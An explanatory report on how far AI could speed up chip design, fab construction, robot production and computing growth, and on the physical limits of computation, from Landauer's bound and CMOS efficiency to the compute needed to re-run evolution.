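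Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip technology would come next, because much of the knowledge behind it passes from one engineer to another outside the AI companies, and experiments need real materials. Production would come last because it needs advanced robots. The order is approximate, since some chip design consists of writing code, and AI has already made progress there.

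### AI in chip design

Chip designers first write code that describes what each circuit should do, simulate it to find errors, then arrange the circuits and wires. Checking the code suits AI agents because a simulation quickly shows whether a change works. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collects the claimed gains. Cadence, which sells design software, says its agents cut a five-week round of checks to less than a day. Its rival Synopsys claims a twofold gain, and up to fivefold in select cases, for the whole process of turning a specification into checked code. Fujitsu reports a gain of 10% to 30% in writing the code.

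Nearly all these figures come from the vendors or their customers, and they use different baselines. The largest gains are for narrow tasks, which makes sense because speeding up some steps leaves the others taking a larger share of the total time. Arranging circuits is harder to speed up, because one run of the layout software can take days or weeks.

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes the most ambitious claim so far. The start-up Architect Labs says its AI turned a specification from two engineers into a checked chip design, called Redwood, in under two weeks. No factory has made Redwood. It runs on a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed efficiency is a projection.

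#### The dispute over Google's layouts

Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place large blocks of circuitry. According to Google's results, reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, it placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. In Trillium, a later TPU, it placed 25 blocks and shortened the wires by 6.2%.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that AlphaChip did worse than human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the test was unfair because Cheng and colleagues had not first trained AlphaChip on other designs, gave it a twentieth as many processes for collecting experience, stopped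 its training early and used older types of chip.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the tests with Google's own pre-trained model, ten times as many of those processes, longer training and 7 nm designs. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires in seven of nine test cases, while AlphaChip had better overall timing in six. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing 900 and a commercial program fewer than three.

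The second test answers most of the objections. But Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip clearly beat two leading commercial programs in a blind test at Google in 2020, and that *Nature*, which published the original results, upheld them after a second review. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the commercial comparison, and Google's data and code were still incomplete in November 2025. Both sides have a stake, since Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip and Kahng helped to create a rival method. Google's repeated use of the layouts suggests they are good, but doesn't show that simpler methods would have done worse. The dispute matters little for the supply of computing, because wires that are 6% shorter add far less than a year's normal improvement in chips.

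#### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI used AI much more widely on Jalapeño, its first chip for running models. It says in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out, when the final design goes to the factory, in nine months. Two to three years is more usual, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. They believe AI helped, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic choices and a strong team.

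AI improved individual arithmetic circuits by 10% to 56%, as Tom's Hardware reports, but it reduced the area of the units that contain such circuits by only 8% to 10%. The reduction in the whole chip's area must be smaller still. People chose the architecture, which probably accounts for more of the chip's performance than these improvements do.

In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips at peak output. That would help OpenAI a good deal, because Shan and colleagues say that power limits the company more than money does. But Jalapeño needs 3 nm wafers, advanced packaging and the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so OpenAI still has to compete with other companies for scarce components.

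### From a finished design to working chips

After tape-out, the factory still has to print and package sample chips, and engineers have to test them. Some faults appear only in real chips, and a corrected design has to go through the factory again. Shan and colleagues' dates imply roughly this timetable for Jalapeño:

| Stage | Approximate dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and design | Mid-2024 to November 2025 | 16 |
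| Making the first samples | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 |
| Testing, corrections and first use | May to December 2026 | 7 |
| Increasing production | 2027 | 12 |

If AI had cut the design time to zero, the other stages would still have taken 25 of the 41 months, so the project would have finished only 1.6 times as fast.

AI can shorten some of the later work too. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, so agents can start writing and testing software before samples arrive. Once the samples worked, software changes took less than two weeks to more than double their output in some settings. OpenAI also overlaps its projects, so new designs can appear more often than every 41 months. Its second chip was well advanced by August 2026, but the designers had to make most of their choices before the first had run in a data centre.

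*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that automated design could test thousands of ideas in weeks, so architects could design for today's AI models instead of guessing what people will run years later. Faster design would reduce how far ahead they have to guess, but on Jalapeño's timetable that would still be one to two years.

#### Printing and yield

Light blurs the very fine patterns on a mask, so engineers use software to distort the mask in a way that makes the pattern print correctly. AI can speed up these calculations. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys planned to release agents for mask design and process simulation by the end of 2026, with people still approving the results. Faster calculations get a new process ready sooner, but they don't make a lithography machine print more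 wafers per hour.

AI could also raise yield by finding the causes of faulty chips. If 67% of the dies on a wafer work, as in the earlier estimate for large AI dies, a perfect process would produce 1.5 times as many working chips. The same 1.5-fold limit applies to HBM if two thirds of the memory dies end up in working stacks. A gain of that size would be very valuable during a shortage, but a factory can get it only once.

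Engineers improve yield by changing a step and examining the wafers that come out. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the factory, they can complete only four rounds of full tests a year when each round builds on the last. AI could run many tests in parallel and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for the wafers before using their results in the next round.

### Improvements to chips already in use

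Software improvements avoid these waits because they reach installed chips as soon as engineers distribute them. They include faster kernels, better scheduling and arithmetic on smaller numbers. In OpenAI's tests on Jalapeño, AI-written code for selected parts of a model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took half of the model's running time, a 1.8-fold gain would make the whole model about 1.3 times as fast:

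1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 1.8) ≈ 1.29

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs a chip at 50% of its peak speed, which can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it. Scheduling has a similar limit, since chips that are busy 80% of the time can do at most 1.25 times as much work. AlphaEvolve's 0.7% saving across Google's fleet came from better scheduling.

Lower precision raises a chip's peak speed. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a program that can tolerate the lower precision could run about twice as fast. The H100 has no faster arithmetic for 4-bit numbers, so a further speedup from using them would need a newer chip.

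If a company started with all three inefficiencies, the largest total gain would be:

2 × 1.25 × 2 = 5

World computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year in late 2026, so a fivefold gain equals about 20 months of new chips. That is a great deal for a company that can't get hardware, but afterwards it would need either more chips or methods that use less arithmetic.

### Building factories and power supplies

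The production loop would need AI to shorten construction projects that depend on many separate companies and public bodies:

| Project | What AI and robots could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Design, permit applications, round-the-clock installation | Curing concrete, waiting for EUV machines, testing wafers |
| Gas power plant | Engineering and assembly | Turbine orders, air permits, pipeline routes |
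| Grid connection | Studies of how a new site affects the grid | Transformers, land rights, public hearings |

Good management can already save a lot of time when building fabs. They go up about twice as fast in Taiwan as in the United States, and physical limits don't explain the difference. AI planners might bring slow regions closer to the best existing practice. Beating that practice would be harder, because concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength and engineers have to test thousands of machines after installing them.

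Planning could help most with delays among suppliers' own suppliers. Suppose ASML, its mirror maker Zeiss and the companies that equip Zeiss each need two years to expand, and they expand one after another because each waits for a firm order from its customer. The extra EUV machines then arrive after six years. If they all expanded at the same time, the wait could fall towards two years. AI could produce the forecast and the schedule, but someone would have to accept the loss if demand didn't appear.

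#### How fast robot production could grow

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes AI directing human workers at first, with robots replacing them later. It estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, combining a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from more people doing manual work. Chipmaking would probably gain less at first, since extra workers can't make up for a shortage of EUV machines.

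Robots could add labour without drawing people from other jobs, but there are few of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Production of industrial robot arms was 570,000, but was doubling only every eight years.

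They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. With unlimited money, a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, which limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year even if humanoids get all of them.

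Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If a tenth of the lower range went to American data-centre sites, those sites would get 150,000 to 300,000 robots, about as many as the 288,000 workers they are expected to lack in 2027. But the robots would need to be as capable as skilled electricians, and they would arrive several years after the shortage.

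Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is more optimistic. Car factories make about 135 billion kg of vehicles a year. If half of that capacity could be switched to making 80 kg robots, production could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. But a billion robots with six planetary reducers each would need about 2,000 times the world's current output of that part. Todd himself says a particular component might become the bottleneck.

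Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. *The Industrial Explosion* considers that case and tentatively suggests that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI planning, the number of robots might double in about a year. The last doubling took six years. A yearly doubling would be slower than the growth of AI computing in 2026, but much faster than ASML's planned 30% growth.

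### Revenue that buys more hardware

AI can also loosen its hardware limits by earning money. OpenAI (2026) calls this a flywheel, in which better models bring in more customers and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. This is already happening at Anthropic, whose revenue grew more than fivefold in the six months after it announced its building programme.

The strength of the loop depends on how much each gigawatt earns. At the prices given earlier, a gigawatt site with its own power supply costs about $33 billion. Suppose a company reinvests half of its revenue:

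| Revenue per gigawatt per year | Reinvested | New capacity per existing gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 0.3 GW |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 1.5 GW |

If the higher figure, from Holbrook and colleagues, is right, revenue alone could pay for growth of 2.5 times a year. If the lower one is right, the company would have to borrow or grow more slowly. Better AI strengthens the loop because customers will pay more for the same hardware.

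Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry can't. If spending on memory doubles while output rises by 25%, the average price rises by 60%, and most of the extra money goes to memory makers' profits. Those profits can pay for new factories, but these take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the wider loop, in which AI enlarges the economy and that growth funds more computing, to be slower than the software loop.

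### Whether the slowest step sets the pace

Forethought gives two reasons why the slowest steps might not limit the overall pace of progress. AI would automate the fast steps first, and the resulting progress would help shorten the slow ones. Many of the slowest steps also contribute little. For example, basic materials science can take decades to affect chips, but it matters less to progress than chip design and ASML's research.

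The second reason applies better to chip technology than to production. A better design can improve a chip without changing its materials, but a factory that lacks one essential machine can't print advanced chips at all. The first reason depends on why a step is slow. AI can help if the cause is a shortage of engineers or a poor schedule, but much less if the cause is a public hearing.

A long lead time also doesn't rule out fast growth:

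yearly growth = (increase in capacity per round of building)^(1 / years per round)

If each round takes four years and multiplies capacity by four, capacity grows by 41% a year. If rounds take two years instead, it doubles every year. If rounds still take four years but each multiplies capacity by 40, it multiplies by 2.5 every year. The slowest step determines how long the first extra chips take to arrive. After that, growth depends as much on how many factories the industry can build at once as on how long each round takes, and the number of factories is limited by the supplier that finds it hardest to expand.

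In the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. If ASML could respond in the same way, its planned growth would rise from 1.3-fold a year to between 1.8-fold and 2.9-fold. That would be remarkable for machines as complicated as ASML's, but it would do little more than let AI computing keep growing at its 2026 rate.

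Growth much faster than that would probably need robots that can build most of their own supply chain. Forethought estimates a 90% chance that all three loops together would eventually accelerate. It also notes that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. This shows that matter can copy itself quickly, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody knows how to make a chip factory grow like a living thing.

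Forethought considers several scenarios plausible. In one, software improves about a thousandfold and stalls, and hardware then expands slowly at first. In another, software improves much more and, before progress slows, produces technology that shortens the hardware delays. The evidence on lead times fits the first scenario better, at least until about 2030, because most of the factories that will supply chips by then are already planned or under construction.

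All of Forethought's odds leave out regulation and conflict. For example, better planning software would not have shortened the Texas governor's audit of data centres.

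## The ultimate physical limits of computation

If chip factories and power supplies kept growing, the energy needed for each operation would eventually limit how much computing the world could do. Chips in 2026 used millions of times more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum, but rapid growth can use up even that margin within decades.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory that held either a 0 or a 1 to a fixed state, which releases heat of at least:

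energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A colder chip would have a lower limit, but on Earth its refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved. Only very slow erasure can reach the limit, because faster erasure takes extra energy.

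An H100 uses 700 joules a second to perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations on 8-bit numbers, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. That is 120 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit, but each operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases about 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The minimum is then 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, and the H100 uses 12 million times as much.

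Most of the difference comes from charging and discharging wires, which takes an energy of roughly capacitance × voltage². Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that an H100 charges about 240 nm of wire for each transistor it switches. With a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre and about 1 volt:

energy per switch ≈ 240 × 10⁻⁹ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1² ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

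This is 17,000 times Landauer's limit. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, of which perhaps 10% switch at each of its 1.83 billion clock ticks per second, so each 8-bit operation involves about 7,300 switches. Multiplying 17,000 by 7,300 gives the factor of 120 million. Ho and colleagues calculated the wire length from the chip's total power, so the 17,000 also includes other losses.

Longer trips cost much more:

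| Step | Energy (10⁻¹⁵ joules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes as much energy as about 530 operations on it. Chips therefore save a lot of energy by using each number many times before fetching the next.

### How much better conventional chips could get

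Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient conventional chips, known as CMOS, could ever become. They chose a plausible range for each quantity that matters and drew random combinations:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to switch a transistor (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire charged per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
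| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Lowering the voltage offers the largest energy saving for wires, because the energy they use depends on the square of the voltage. In theory, transistors could work at 0.036 volts. But at that voltage, a transistor that was on would carry at most about four times as much current as one that was off, which is too small a difference for reliable circuits.

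The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplication energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, or roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The B200 is already about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100, so conventional chips need a further 140-fold gain to reach the central estimate. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, that will take about 15 years. Progress might stall earlier, because Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leave out memory access.

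The limit also sets a minimum price for computing, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed costs about $2 million. At the central limit, it would cost about $10,000.

### Reversible and other designs

A reversible circuit keeps enough information for its inputs to be worked out from its outputs. It can calculate a result, copy it, and then run backwards to undo the intermediate calculations instead of erasing their results. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to steps that erase nothing.

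To save energy in practice, the hardware must also recover the charge in its wires instead of turning it into heat, which it can do by charging the wires slowly. Running ten times slower wastes roughly a tenth as much energy per operation, but the same output then takes ten times as many chips. Reversible computing would therefore ease a power shortage but worsen a chip shortage.

Ho and colleagues also exclude several other designs from their limit. Computing inside the memory would mean moving data long distances less often, and optical links could replace some wires. Analogue circuits, which represent numbers as continuous voltages, could multiply with fewer transistors but would make more errors. Companies still trained and ran their leading models on conventional digital chips in 2026.

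### The 20-watt brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Comparing it with a chip requires an estimate of how much computing it does. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a central figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*). Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give the cost of simulating one neuron at different levels of detail, which can be multiplied by the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons:

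| Estimate | Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP per joule | Compared with a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple neurons | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 1.2× |
| Cotra's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 12× |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400× |

The brain could thus be about as efficient as a B200 or a thousand times more efficient. All three figures measure what a chip would need to imitate the brain, and the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic.

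The comparison does show that 20 watts is enough for a researcher's thinking. An agent on long tasks needs about 530 watts of site power, by the earlier estimate, and still can't do a researcher's whole job, so a large improvement must be physically possible. The comparison doesn't show whether silicon can achieve that improvement, or whether it would come from better chips or better software. The brain also has to learn for decades, can't load another brain's knowledge and can't run arbitrary programs.

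### Forethought's estimate of the remaining room

Forethought measures how far AI could progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute:

| Source of progress | Main assumption | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training can become far more efficient than human learning | 12 (range 9 to 15) |
| Chip efficiency | Conventional chips improve 200-fold, then new designs approach Landauer's limit | 2, then 6 in total |
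| Energy on Earth | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and solar power expands energy supply 3,000-fold | 5 |
| Energy from the whole Sun | Collectors in space capture all its light | 9 more |

Forethought estimates that improvements in software, chips and energy on Earth could together increase effective compute by 23 orders of magnitude. It equates the 12 from software with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has so far. Forethought calls these estimates rough, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

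The software figure has the weakest support. Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ FLOP, and that a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP while learning. That difference accounts for five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives in focused study, and because AI could have better data and algorithms than the brain.

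Twelve orders of magnitude would reduce a 10²⁹ FLOP training run to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could do in 50 seconds at full speed. With today's methods, that is enough to train a billion-parameter model on the text of about 125 novels. A different kind of learning might need far less compute, and some software gains might work only in large training runs, but nobody has shown that training can become this efficient. The 10²⁴ FLOP figure also leaves out evolution, which gave every newborn a brain ready to learn.

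Forethought's limit for chips assumes that each operation loses only 10 bits of information, but an ordinary multiplier loses information at many of its internal steps. Ho and colleagues put the minimum for a 4-bit multiplier at about 30 switches, which implies about 120 for an 8-bit one. At 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch, their lowest figure for reliable operation, the limit is 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. That is about a hundredth of Forethought's limit, and counting the wires would lower it further. Getting closer to Forethought's limit would require circuits that are at least partly reversible. Without them, the possible improvement is nearer four orders of magnitude than six.

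Reaching Forethought's energy figure would also require a huge amount of construction. The world uses about 3.5 TW of electricity on average, and 3,000 times that is 10,500 TW. To supply that much, solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover more than half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Covering 1% of the surface, about 5 million km², would provide roughly 180 TW. If AI used 30% of that, it would have about 2,300 times the 24 GW that the world's installed AI chips could draw at the end of 2025.

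Combined with a 140-fold improvement in conventional chips, this would raise the world's AI computing capacity about 300,000-fold. At the 2.6-fold annual growth of late 2026, that would take only 13 years. Forethought's 11 orders of magnitude of growth from chips and energy on Earth would last only 27 years at that rate, and capturing all of the Sun's light would add another 22. Hardware growth must therefore slow sharply within a few decades, but physical limits allow a large expansion before then.

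### Repeating evolution by brute force

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so a computer that repeated the process should in principle be able to produce intelligence too. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing this would take. They start from about 10²⁴ neurons in the world's insects, raise this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals, and suppose a computer simulates a billion years of all these neurons' activity in one year. The computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on the detail of the simulation. The low end looks too low, since the simplest neuron model they describe gives about 10³⁴.

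Cotra's central estimate is about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at a time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. Spread over a billion years, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, the total works out to about 3,000 FLOP per second for each creature. Cotra gave only 10% weight to the idea that training transformative AI, with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

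The true figure could be much higher. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the estimate covers the animals' brains but not their environment. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collect estimates of 10⁴⁵ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth. Shulman and Bostrom think a much simpler artificial environment would probably work better, because it could test intelligence directly.

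Ahuja and Schmidt also made a draft estimate of the most computing that evolution could have done with the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. These bounds are hard to reproduce. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and a billion years of that energy, used at the brain's efficiency of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, would give about 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The energy in sunlight therefore doesn't rule out a figure well above 10⁴¹ FLOP.

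Another objection is that evolution may have been extremely lucky. People can only exist on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it failed to evolve on countless others, so its success on Earth doesn't prove that rerunning evolution once would produce it again. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that this could increase the computation needed by up to six orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom think the objection is at least partly answered by evidence such as similar abilities evolving separately in different animals, but how fully depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

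#### Time and energy

Even Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is far out of reach. Twenty million H100e performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would need:

10⁴¹ / (2 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁸ seconds ≈ 160 billion years

By late 2026 the stock was probably closer to 50 million H100e, and an H100's peak 8-bit speed is twice as high. Together these cut the time to about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Finishing in one year would take 32 billion times as many chips.

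Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025 work out to about 1.1 kilowatts of data-centre power per H100e. At that rate, the energy needed is about 5.5 × 10²⁸ joules. The table compares it with more efficient hardware and with the roughly 31,000 TWh of electricity the world uses each year:

| Hardware | 8-bit operations per joule | Energy for 10⁴¹ operations (joules) | Years of world electricity use |
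|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data centres, end of 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 500 million |
| Central limit for conventional chips | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 800,000 |
| Forethought's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 30 |

If capacity grew 300,000-fold from its level at the end of 2025, the simulation would still take about 300,000 years. Finishing it in a year would require all 11 orders of magnitude of growth that Forethought estimates are possible for chips and energy on Earth.

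### Why guided search is cheaper

Natural selection wastes most of its trials. Shulman and Bostrom note that it keeps producing mutations that are reliably lethal, doesn't use the outcome of one mutation to predict that of a similar one, and selects heavily for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer could avoid this waste. They say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and find no good basis for a narrower estimate.

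Modern AI training calculates how to change a model's parameters instead of mutating them at random. After the model makes a prediction, the training program works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. For a model with a billion parameters, this takes about twice as much compute as making the prediction, while changing the parameters one at a time would take a billion separate tests. Another of Cotra's estimates assumes this method can search for a design much more efficiently than evolution did, and its central figure is 10³³ FLOP. The chips of late 2026 could do that much computation in about 300 years.

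Using a language model to propose programs further reduces the compute a search needs, because the model has learned from human code and research which changes tend to work. The search over 1,000 kernels described earlier used at most 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It had a far easier problem than evolution, began with a working program and could test each proposal in seconds. Guided search needs so little compute largely because it starts from what evolution and human culture have already produced. The model used in the kernel search may have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, on text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

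Guided search covers a narrower range of designs than evolution does. A language model tends to propose changes that resemble its training data, so it may never try a strange design that blind mutation would eventually reach. Someone also has to choose a score that rewards the right abilities, whereas evolution needed only survival and reproduction. Evolution has produced general intelligence at least once, but guided search has no such precedent, so the small amount of computation it needs per attempt doesn't show that it would succeed.
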